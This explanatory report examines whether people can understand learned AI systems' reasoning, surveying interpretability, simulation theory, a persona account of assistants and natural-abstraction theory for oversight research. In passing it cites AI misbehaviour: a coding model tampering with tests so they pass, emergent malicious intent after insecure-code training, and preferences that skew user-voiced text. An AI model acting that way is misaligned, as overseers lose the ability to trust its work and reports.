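# Whether People Can Understand the Reasoning of Learned AI Systems

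## What it means to understand a machine's reasoning

Most of today's artificial intelligence consists of learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. Engineers set up a training procedure, supply examples and get back a program that can translate a sentence or pick a chess move by a method nobody specified. It is an open question whether people could follow that method if someone laid it out for them.

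Understanding a system's reasoning matters most to overseers, the people who judge whether its output or conduct is acceptable, such as a doctor considering a machine's diagnosis or an engineer reviewing code that a model wrote. An overseer who understands how the system reached its result may be able to tell a sound result from a lucky one. Without that understanding, she has to rely on the system's track record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to consulting an oracle, where every reason for believing the answer lies outside the answer. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to give overseers and scientists a better basis for judging these systems.

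### How a network comes by its method

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic operations. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The first layer multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as turning every negative sum into zero. The resulting numbers are called activations, and each unit that produces one is called a neuron. These activations are the input to the next layer, and so on until the last layer gives the answer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

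Language models are the networks behind chatbots. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The network returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write a paragraph, the software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program compares each prediction with the token that really came next, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. Engineers call this gradient descent, and they repeat it over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody supplies a method for keeping track of who did what in a story, and training doesn't produce a written one. If the network ends up with such a method, it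 exists only in the values of billions of weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the company designs the rules of training, and the specific behaviour emerges from them.

The builders of a learned system can read every weight, rerun any input and alter any activation as precisely as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken their position to that of a biologist who knows the exact reactions in every cell of an animal's body. Such a biologist would still have to find out how the animal hunts. Working through the arithmetic does not help either. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) considers a person who does one multiplication or addition a second. That person would need hundreds of years to complete a single forward pass through a model with 7 billion weights, which would produce the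 probabilities for one token.

### Computation, written reasoning, result

People who ask how a machine reasons can mean different things. Suppose a mathematician asks a language model to prove a theorem. The model writes two pages of working, in which it drops one approach and tries another, and then sets out a proof. The proof is the result. The two pages are the written reasoning, which researchers also call the chain of thought. The internal computation is the layers of arithmetic that produced every token in both.

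A person can check a proof line by line and be sure it is correct while knowing nothing else about the system that produced it. A chess program gives her less to go on, because it produces only a move, and even an expert may need a long time to see the move's purpose.

A model's written reasoning is an output, but it can also be part of the calculation, because every later token depends on the text so far. Researchers have to find out how much of the calculation it carries. OpenAI considers reading this text useful now for spotting conduct such as deception, but brittle if relied on fully. The company contrasts it with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the internal computation, which needs fewer assumptions but has so far been less immediately useful.

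### Legible, faithful, intelligible

A text or a proof is legible if a competent reader can follow its steps. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the result. Reasoning is intelligible if a person with time, tools and good explanations could understand it well enough to predict new cases.

An explanation of a model's reasoning can be easy to understand without being faithful to what the model does. In Python, for example, a string that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. Suppose a language model gets this right, and there are two accounts of how. In one, the model copies the mark that opened the string. In the other, it uses whichever mark is more common in the file. Both accounts are easy to understand, and both predict every closing mark correctly in a file that uses only one kind. In a file that mixes the two, they give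 different predictions whenever a string opens with the less common mark, and a person who believed the wrong account would then expect the wrong closing mark. A full printout of the model's multiplications would be faithful, but no reader could use it to predict the model's output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, which is a stronger requirement, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. At each layer, over a stated range of inputs, the activations that the explanation implies should be close to the model's actual activations. The two rival accounts of the quotation marks give the same outputs on tidy files, so distinguishing them requires examining the model's internals or testing it on an untidy file.

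OpenAI's researchers trained small language models with the vast majority of weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections, and then pruned a model down to the smallest circuit that could still close a string correctly. The circuit included two neurons in an early layer, which detect a quotation mark and its kind, and a later step that finds the mark across the intervening tokens and copies its kind to the end of the string. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed everything else, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. These results strongly support the copying account, but they may not settle the matter. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from a project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates the main results but reports evidence that circuits obtained this way do not match the model's true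 computation. If so, the pruning may have produced a simple mechanism that the original model does not use.

An explanation can also be faithful without helping the reader understand. Schut gives the example of adversarial images, which are altered so slightly that people often see no change, although the classifier's answer flips. Such an image is in a sense a true explanation, because it shows exactly what would have made the answer different, but most people learn nothing from it. They need a description that is shorter than the behaviour it covers and lets them reconstruct that behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also tie understanding to compression, but they caution that being shorter is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original too.

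### The level at which people want to understand

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr set out three levels at which one can study any system that processes information. The computational level concerns the system's goal, including what problem it solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level concerns the steps the system takes and the representations those steps operate on. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. In the quotation mark example, the goal is to end the string as Python requires, the algorithm (if OpenAI's circuit is faithful) is to look back and copy, and the implementation is a set of multiplications on a chip.

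Researchers have applied Marr's scheme to neural networks, which helps show what people don't understand about them. Engineers know nearly everything about the implementation. They also know something about the goal, because they chose the training task, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes to study how that function shapes the models. They know least about the level in between, the algorithm and representations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) rightly calls it a trivial use of the scheme to label the forward pass the algorithm and the lists of activations the representations. The same paper notes that some earlier work applied Marr's levels to the training process. There the algorithm is the learning rule, which people wrote and understand. A developer who claims to know how a model works may mean only that they understand the learning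 rule.

So people usually want the algorithm, in a form that lets them predict what the system would do with a different input. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) takes the stricter view that understanding a neural system ultimately requires all three levels, though it concedes that a single study may not cover them all. That seems to be more than an overseer needs, since she can do her job without understanding the chip.

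How much detail a person needs depends on what they have to decide. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a remark they call Dmitry's Koan, which says that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a model away from some habit, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a much more detailed one. According to Schut, someone looking for harmful behaviour needs an explanation that describes the model accurately, whereas a biologist who uses a model to study disease cares more that the explanation describes the disease accurately.

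### Machine concepts and human concepts

An account of an algorithm has to name the things the algorithm works on. In the Python case the names already exist, since everyone who reads code has the concept of an opening quotation mark. Other algorithms may work on things that people have no word for, and perhaps no concept of.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi picture this as two overlapping sets, the machine's concepts, C_M, and the human interpreter's concepts, C_H. If C_M lay entirely inside C_H, the interpreter could immediately understand every concept the machine computes with. In their picture, some machine concepts fall outside C_H, in the region C_M \ C_H. Some of these are alien concepts, which matter to the model's computation but which nobody can effectively translate into terms people understand.

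Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether a distinction counts as one of the machine's concepts. Grammatical number is a simple example. The activations must carry information about whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The network must use that information, so that erasing it makes the network worse at choosing verbs. The network must also be capable of getting the number wrong, so if researchers copy the "plural" pattern into a sentence about one dog, the network should start to treat the dog as several. A pattern that merely correlates with plurals fails the second test. In this report, a feature is a property that a network both represents and uses, and a machine concept is a distinction that a network both represents and uses, whether or not people share it.

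Most of the interesting cases are concepts that people have no word for but could learn. A beginner at chess has no concept of zugzwang, a position in which a player would be fine if he did not have to move, but he can learn it in an afternoon. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), start from the premise that people and machines categorize the world differently and conclude that researchers should coin new words for the machine's distinctions. That proposal makes sense only if people can learn a good part of C_M \ C_H. C_H also differs from person to person, so a failed explanation is weak evidence that a concept is alien to people in general. The explanation may have been poor, or the listener may have lacked the background.

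In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) think the untranslatable region deserves a research programme. They draw the picture a little differently, with the human-interpretable part as a subset of the model's own distinctions. Their most useful point, which holds on either picture, is that finding a concept and interpreting it are separate achievements. Researchers could locate a pattern of activations, measure when it is active, and show by experiment that it changes the model's behaviour without being able to say what it represents. Nobody knows how many alien concepts there are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or none are vital to behaviour. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and offer no argument for it.

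### From a finding to a better judgment

An explanation method is any procedure that turns a system's workings into something one can offer a person as an account of them. Four kinds come up again and again:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property, such as the tense of a sentence, off a network's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a long list of candidate features, of which only a few are active at a time.
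- An intervention deletes, swaps or adds to activations in the middle of a forward pass, to see what happens to the output.
- Reading the written reasoning means going through the chain of thought for signs of how the system reached its answer.

Probes can detect only properties that researchers thought to look for. Schut warns that networks can encode many properties by chance without using them, so a probe's finding needs support from an intervention. Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to name the features beforehand, but they assume that features are sparse and correspond to directions in activation space.

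Even a sound finding needs further work before it can help an overseer. For example, a model that writes software may sometimes make a failing test pass by tampering with the test. Someone must first find the pattern of activations behind this behaviour and confirm that the behaviour depends on it.

Someone then has to describe the pattern in human terms. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) states that a person and a machine each form their own concepts of the same input, and that a name can carry over from one to the other only if its meaning stays the same. If researchers labeled the pattern "tampering" but it was also active when the model legitimately repaired a faulty test, the label would mislead everyone who relied on it.

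The engineer who reviews the model's code still has to learn the concept well enough to recognise instances she has not been shown. Ayonrinde argues in *Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (2025) that a good explanation must be faithful, understandable to the interpreter and effectively communicated, and criticises mechanistic work for concentrating on faithfulness.

Last, she has to use what she learned. When the next piece of code arrives with the model's confident summary, the explanation is useful only if she rejects what she should reject and passes what she should pass. The following sections use "transfer" to mean this kind of success, in which a person who received an explanation judges or predicts new cases better than she did without it.

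## The argument from shared cognitive architecture

A doctor who hears a colleague's diagnosis can usually work out how he reached it, although she knows next to nothing about the neurons in his head. One explanation is that her own head contains the same kind of equipment. People might then understand a machine in the same way, provided its equipment resembled theirs. The argument has three premises:

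1. People understand one another because they have the same mental machinery, and each can use her own as a model of someone else's.
2. A system with similar machinery would be readable in the same way.
3. Some learned systems are similar enough.

People could therefore read the reasoning of those systems. In Marr's terms, the similarity has to lie at the algorithmic level, in the steps a mind takes and the representations it works on, since nobody who argues this way thinks that a chip physically resembles a brain.

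### Using one's own mind as a model

The first premise comes from simulation theory, which philosophers developed in the 1980s to explain how people understand each other's minds. Jane Heal argued in *Replication and Functionalism* (1986) that people predict what someone will decide by imagining themselves in that person's situation and working out what they would think there. On the rival view, people derive these predictions from a largely unspoken theory of psychology. Heal argued that they need no such theory, only the assumption that the other person is a thinker like themselves.

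Alvin Goldman gave a more mechanical description in *Interpretation Psychologized* (1989). The predictor feeds pretend beliefs and desires into her own decision-making system, then attributes the resulting decision to the other person instead of acting on it. Goldman cited a study in which people were told about two travellers who reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone expected the second man to be more upset. It seems unlikely that they reached this judgment by applying a theory of how people react to missed flights.

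Goldman's procedure works only if the predictor's mechanism responds to its inputs much as the other person's does. Heal's later work assumes less, and focuses on how a predictor can follow the rational links between another person's thoughts by thinking about the same subject matter. People might be able to understand a machine with quite different mechanisms in this way, if it reasons well about things that people also know. The argument from shared architecture depends on something closer to Goldman's version.

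Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, uses the same premise to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he gives an evolutionary reason why people's minds are alike. A complex faculty depends on many genes working together. If it needed ten genes, and each occurred independently in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. Selection can build such a faculty only if nearly everyone has those genes, so people share their complex psychological machinery. That makes it reasonable to guess at another person's thoughts by consulting one's own. Nothing similar forces an AI to resemble its builders, but people still consult their own thoughts to predict it, and their guesses can be confident and wrong.

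Yudkowsky was writing about every AI someone might build. Language models are unusual because people wrote most of the text they learn to predict. The disputed part of the argument is whether this makes them similar enough to people for people to understand their reasoning.

### The character and the model behind it

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how training on human text could produce something that people can understand in the way they understand each other. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David for a job reference, but David secretly wants the same job. To predict the next sentence well, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. So during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it further on dialogues between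 a user and an AI assistant. On this account, this second phase, post-training, mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users are talking to that character.

The account explains some odd experimental results. When researchers train a model to slip security flaws into code, it also starts to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This doesn't happen if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of person would behave in each way. Someone who slips in flaws unasked is probably malicious, whereas someone who supplies them on request is only being helpful. Researchers also found evidence inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, where a feature that strongly controls this spread of bad behaviour is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pre-training text.

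Marks and colleagues conclude that people can productively reason about the Assistant as they would about a person. They expect dangerous behaviour to have familiar causes, such as ambition or resentment. They admit that the internal evidence may make their account look stronger than it is, because features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates.

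This is encouraging for an overseer, but it supports the argument's conclusion more than its third premise. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the language model that produces it, and regard attributing beliefs or goals to the model itself as fraught. An overseer might foresee that the Assistant will refuse a harmful request and still not know how the model translates a poem, much as a reader can predict what a character in a novel will do without knowing how the novelist composes a sentence.

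It is also unclear how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant character explains. Views range from what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, in which the model is a neutral engine and all the goals belong to the characters it simulates, to the "shoggoth" view, in which the model has its own, possibly inscrutable goals and merely plays the Assistant. In one of their tests, a user says that a coin flip will decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it strongly disfavours, and the model then continues the user's sentence. In one example, it gave a probability of 88% to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other, whereas the same model before post-training was typically close to even. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues do not think such results settle the question.

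Marks and colleagues point out that networks trained from scratch by trial and error, with no human examples, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. If such networks pursue goals, that behavior cannot come from a human character. Language models could become more like these networks as developers put more effort into post-training, although Marks and colleagues saw no sign during 2025 that their account was becoming less reliable.

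### Mistakes that look human

If an AI system makes the same reasoning mistakes as people, it might reason in a similar way. People accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is true than when it is absurd. For example, they may accept that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water, though the conclusion doesn't follow. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same tendency in language models. Like people, the models were also better at testing a rule when it described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary.

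*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a post that takes its examples from an older OpenAI model, disputes the inference from such errors. It argues that a system can predict a process well without working the same way. A programmer can often say what a short Python program will print without translating it into machine instructions and executing them one at a time, as the computer does. A model that predicts human sentences may likewise use a method that no human writer used. An imaginary predictor with unlimited computing power could match human text perfectly, and few people would conclude that it thinks as they do.

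The author thinks the errors look alike because the model and an inattentive person perform about equally well at the task, and because some tasks have no clear right answer. In one transcript, for example, somebody sets a variable to 3 and the computer then displays it as 4. Anyone asked what comes next can only guess.

Equal skill doesn't fully explain the errors in logic, however. Two test-takers with the same score could fail on different questions, but people and models both lean towards believable conclusions. A sceptic could better explain this by arguing that believable sentences are more common in the training text, so a good predictor would favour them whatever method it used. One reader of the post suggested instead that the models do what people do when they make a snap judgment, and proposed training a person and a network on the same unfamiliar stream of data to see whether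 they make the same mistakes. Another listed more than a dozen papers comparing language models with recordings of brain activity. The author replied that these papers concern the parts of the brain that process language, and that human thought involves much more than that.

Models also make mistakes that people rarely make. Marks and colleagues mention models that can do advanced mathematics but state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its written reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself again. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a human-like character and failing, much as an author who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write a character who is wrong about it too. That may be true, but if every error that people rarely make counts as a flaw in the portrayal, an overseer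 cannot use the character to predict those errors.

### A workspace inside the model

Behaviour gives only limited evidence of whether two systems work alike, so it helps to compare their internal workings too. Global workspace theory, a theory of the human mind, makes such a comparison possible. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes conscious, in the sense that the person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors.

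Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that does this job in Anthropic's Claude models. They started with the patterns of activation that a model is in a position to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Take the activations h at one layer and one token position. Calculate how a tiny change in each number would change the activations of the final layer, at that position and at every later one. The table of these sensitivities is a matrix called the Jacobian.
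2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in a thousand prompts of ordinary text. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer. The average keeps a pattern's general tendency to make the model say a word and removes most of what is peculiar to one context.
3. To read an activation, multiply it by J, which estimates its eventual effect on the final layer. Then apply W, the matrix the model itself uses to turn final activations into a score for every token. In symbols, the readout is softmax(W · norm(J · h)), where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
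4. Sort the tokens. The top few are the words that this activation disposes the model to say, now or later.

The lens gives each token its own direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of vectors one can form by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

The researchers tested whether the model uses what the lens shows by swapping one concept for another in the middle of a forward pass. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku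 4.5.

A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected.

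The swaps affected only some of the model's behavior. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped its internal representation of Spanish for that of French. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when told to do so. When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space directions across many layers, the model could still classify sentiment and extract facts from a text, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. This resembles the division in people between deliberate thought and automatic processing, such as that which keeps a cyclist upright.

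According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited comments from several experts, including two neuroscientists who had helped develop the workspace theory of the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark and stress that the division appeared in training without anyone building it in. They also list differences between the model and the brain. The brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction. The brain's workspace probably relies on specialised cells, while J-space shares its neurons with everything else. The model has no body and no lasting memory of its own past. Its workspace may hold about six coherent ideas at a time, spread over the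 layers, compared with the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory.

This is the best evidence that some learned systems are similar enough to people for us to understand their reasoning, although most of it comes from one company's study of its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The similarity is in how the model organises information, and it covers a small part of the model's internal activity. J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Much of the rest seems to keep track of grammar, and variation is a poor measure of importance, since the small J-space part of a concept produced most of the effect in the swap experiments.

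A bigger difficulty is that the lens can return only words from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it misses many concepts that take several tokens to express. A machine concept that people have no word for would presumably appear as a jumble of loosely related words, or not at all. Pierucci and colleagues make a similar complaint about methods that start from human labels, which efficiently find the concepts that people and models share but reveal little about the rest. The researchers also needed a matrix with millions of entries to find the spider, whereas simulation theory would have them consult their own minds.

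### Different learning, different patterns of ability

People and language models acquire their abilities in very different ways. A model is trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, it doesn't need to find food or maintain friendships, and its weights are usually fixed before release. But separately trained networks can still develop similar representations, so different histories do not guarantee different results. One way to check whether models resemble people is to compare where each succeeds and fails.

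Psychologists use factor analysis to do this for people. They give many people the same questions, see which questions the same people tend to get right or wrong, and look for a few underlying variables, called factors, that would account for the pattern. A psychologist then has to interpret each factor. If one mostly affects questions about rotating shapes, the psychologist may call it spatial ability.

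In a 2026 study, researchers factor-analysed the answers of people and six language models to tests of reasoning and chemistry, and experts could not interpret the models' factors. If that result holds up, a model can give the same correct answers as a chemistry student while its abilities group in ways that no chemist recognises. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) reports a similar mismatch on a humour questionnaire that sorts people's answers into four styles. None of six language models reproduced these styles, and their answers had little in common with the human pattern, whereas different subsamples of people agreed closely with each other.

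Some factors found for machines are easier to interpret. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) treats 5,055 models as test-takers on 858 questions and finds three factors with sensible names: quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and resistance to misconceptions. These names largely follow the published tests from which the questions came. The factors describe how models differ from one another, so researchers can name them without being able to say how any one model's abilities fit together.

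A factor also summarizes answers without revealing the method behind them. An uninterpretable factor could reflect alien reasoning, but it could equally reflect sensitivity to the wording of a question. Written reasoning provides some independent evidence that models and people reason differently. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reports that on messy problems such as moral dilemmas, models fall back on plain step-by-step processing, while people more often reframe the problem or work backward from the goal. Together, these studies make it risky to assume that a model uses human methods because it matches human scores.

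### How well people know their own reasons

Even if an AI system shared human cognitive architecture, it might not be able to give overseers a true account of how it reached its answer, because people often can't give one about themselves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

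In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then named a brand of detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide. They explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson also described the situation to outsiders and asked what would influence a person in it. The outsiders' guesses closely resembled the participants' reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants had given reasons that seemed plausible, as anyone from the same culture would, and had not observed the causes of their behaviour.

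Later work supports a milder version of this. Dehaene and Naccache hold that people can introspect accurately, but mainly on slow, step-by-step reasoning. They also cite choice blindness experiments, in which a person picks the more attractive of two photographed faces and the experimenter secretly hands over the other one. Many people then explain why they chose the face they were handed. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to a language model whose description of how it adds two numbers does not match its internal computation.

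These results also count against the first premise. If people predicted others by running their own cognitive machinery, they should have predicted the preference for the right-hand stockings, since they presumably share it. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols used findings of this kind against simulation theory in *Folk Psychology: Simulation or Tacit Theory?* (1992). A defender of the theory can answer that imagining a table of stockings is a poor substitute for standing at one. Even so, shared machinery seems to make people much better at producing plausible accounts of each other than accurate ones.

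In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, partly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. People accept a judge's explanation in terms of her beliefs and goals without asking for an account of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of the same kind should generally be enough for a machine.

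A complete account of a system's internal computation is too much to ask. But a judge's stated reasons are useful partly because those who hear them have long experience of other people. They know that a judge may be tired or prejudiced, and an appeal court can look for the signs. Nobody has comparable experience with a system that handles advanced mathematics but gets wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. A machine can also meet a higher standard more easily, since engineers can rerun the same case a thousand times with one detail changed. If the system's stated reasons correctly predict when its decision will change, an overseer has evidence for relying on them that she seldom has for a colleague's reasons.

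## The argument from learning about the same world

A person can use her own mind as a model of a machine's only if the two work alike. Another argument for expecting people to understand machines doesn't require this similarity. On this argument, a system's concepts depend mainly on what it has to predict, so very different systems that learn about the same world should arrive at many of the same concepts.

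A mouse running from a cat has to keep track of the cat's position and direction, because they affect what happens to it. It can ignore the movement of any one hair on the cat, because noise makes that movement's effect on the mouse unpredictable. A robot mouse would have to track the cat's position and direction too, whatever its software looked like. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) uses the example of the living mouse. The paper summarizes and critiques the work of John Wentworth, the AI safety researcher who developed this argument furthest.

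### The natural abstraction hypothesis

LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* quotes Wentworth's hypothesis that the physical world "abstracts well", meaning that the information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than a full description of the system. According to the hypothesis, a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries, and these summaries are the concepts people typically use.

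A spinning gear shows why different minds might settle on the same summary. Someone standing a few feet away may care about its speed or temperature, but nobody keeps track of the thermal motion of one particular atom. The speed is also easy to find, because measuring any small patch of the gear reveals it. Wentworth proposed that natural abstractions are built from information like this, which a learner can get from many different places.

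The hypothesis allows machines to have concepts that people do not yet have. As Chan, Lang and Jenner explain it, a general-purpose learner can learn a natural abstraction when it becomes relevant, much as someone who has never seen snow can learn what it is from a few examples. They make an exception for concepts too complex for a human brain. So the set of machine concepts that people lack, C_M \ C_H, could be large without being alien, provided that people could learn most of it.

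### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, put part of this into mathematics. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, and let Λ be a latent. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
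- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error, measured in bits. For redundancy, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part, H(Λ | Xᵢ), must be at most a small number ε.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias (the long-run share of flips that land heads), and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then 1,000 more. If the first batch contains 700 heads, she will expect about 700 in the second. But if she already knew the bias was 0.7, the first batch would not change her expectations about the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also nearly satisfies redundancy, because either batch alone is enough to estimate it to within roughly 0.03, so the bias, rounded a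 little, is an approximate natural latent.

Other summaries of the flips fail one of the two conditions. A complete record of the first batch satisfies mediation, since anyone who has it can learn nothing more from that batch, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. The side that came up more often is close to redundant, since it will usually be the same in both batches, but it fails mediation. A coin that favours heads might land heads 55% of the time or 95%, so even if Carol knew which side came up more often, the first batch would still help her predict the second.

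Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. The two batches share information only through the mediating latent, and a redundant latent is information they share, so the mediating latent must contain it. The coin's bias therefore nearly determines which side came up more often. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with one bit for the result of a fair flip. Given this figure, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias very close to one half.

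### What the theorem gives two agents

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Their models make the same predictions, and each uses latents that satisfy mediation, but Alice knows nothing else about how Bob's model works. She can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. The central theorem guarantees this when her latent is natural. Otherwise, Bob might be using a latent from which hers cannot be calculated. For example, he could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, so Alice can be certain only if her latent can be recovered from each part alone.

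Alice might think about the coin's bias, while Bob, an engineer, thinks about its centre of mass and the wear on its edges. If their predictions agree, some formula turns Bob's variables into the bias Alice uses. There may be no formula in the other direction, because coins with different shapes can have the same bias. Two natural latents for the same parts, however, can always be translated into each other.

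The direction matters for oversight. If Alice is the overseer and Bob is the machine, the theorem implies that her natural concepts are present somewhere in the machine's latents. That would help her check whether the machine represents something she cares about. But to understand the machine's reasoning, she needs its concepts in her own terms. The theorem guarantees this only if the machine's latents are natural and her own satisfy mediation, meaning they account for everything the two parts have in common. People rarely have such complete models. For example, a doctor's concept of a disease may leave some correlation between two scans unexplained, and the machine may have a variable for exactly that correlation.

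The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also demanding. Small errors in mediation or redundancy only slightly weaken the result, but a LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents* acknowledges that no such guarantee covers small disagreements in predictions. The assumption fails when people want a machine's advice because it predicts better than they do, which is often the case. The theorem can still apply to the parts of the world that both agents predict equally well, even if they disagree about others, but a natural latent may not exist there.

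### Objections to the theory

Two years before this theorem, one of Chan, Lang and Jenner's complaints was that earlier results described what happens at infinite distance, where even the speed of the gear is an irrelevant detail. The theorem resolves this complaint because it applies to finite systems and gives an upper limit on the error.

Their objection about encoding still stands. The theory covers how much information one variable contains about another, but not how hard that information is to extract. Some mathematical functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a machine stored the coin's bias in the output of such a function, the bias would be a function of the machine's latent, as the theorem requires, but no overseer could calculate it. The theorem therefore guarantees that a translation exists, but not that a person could find it and follow it.

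The results also depend on how one divides the system into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. The position of either particle reveals which side they are on, so this information is redundant. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the parts, but an overseer cannot be sure that a network divides up the world as she does.

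There was also no theorem showing that learning systems acquire natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system with limited storage that needs to predict one part of the world from another will tend to use a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. This seems plausible, but it is not a proof about gradient descent. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that experiments would do more than theorems to settle the question, and Wentworth has also said that the hypothesis needs empirical tests.

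### Whether networks come to resemble each other

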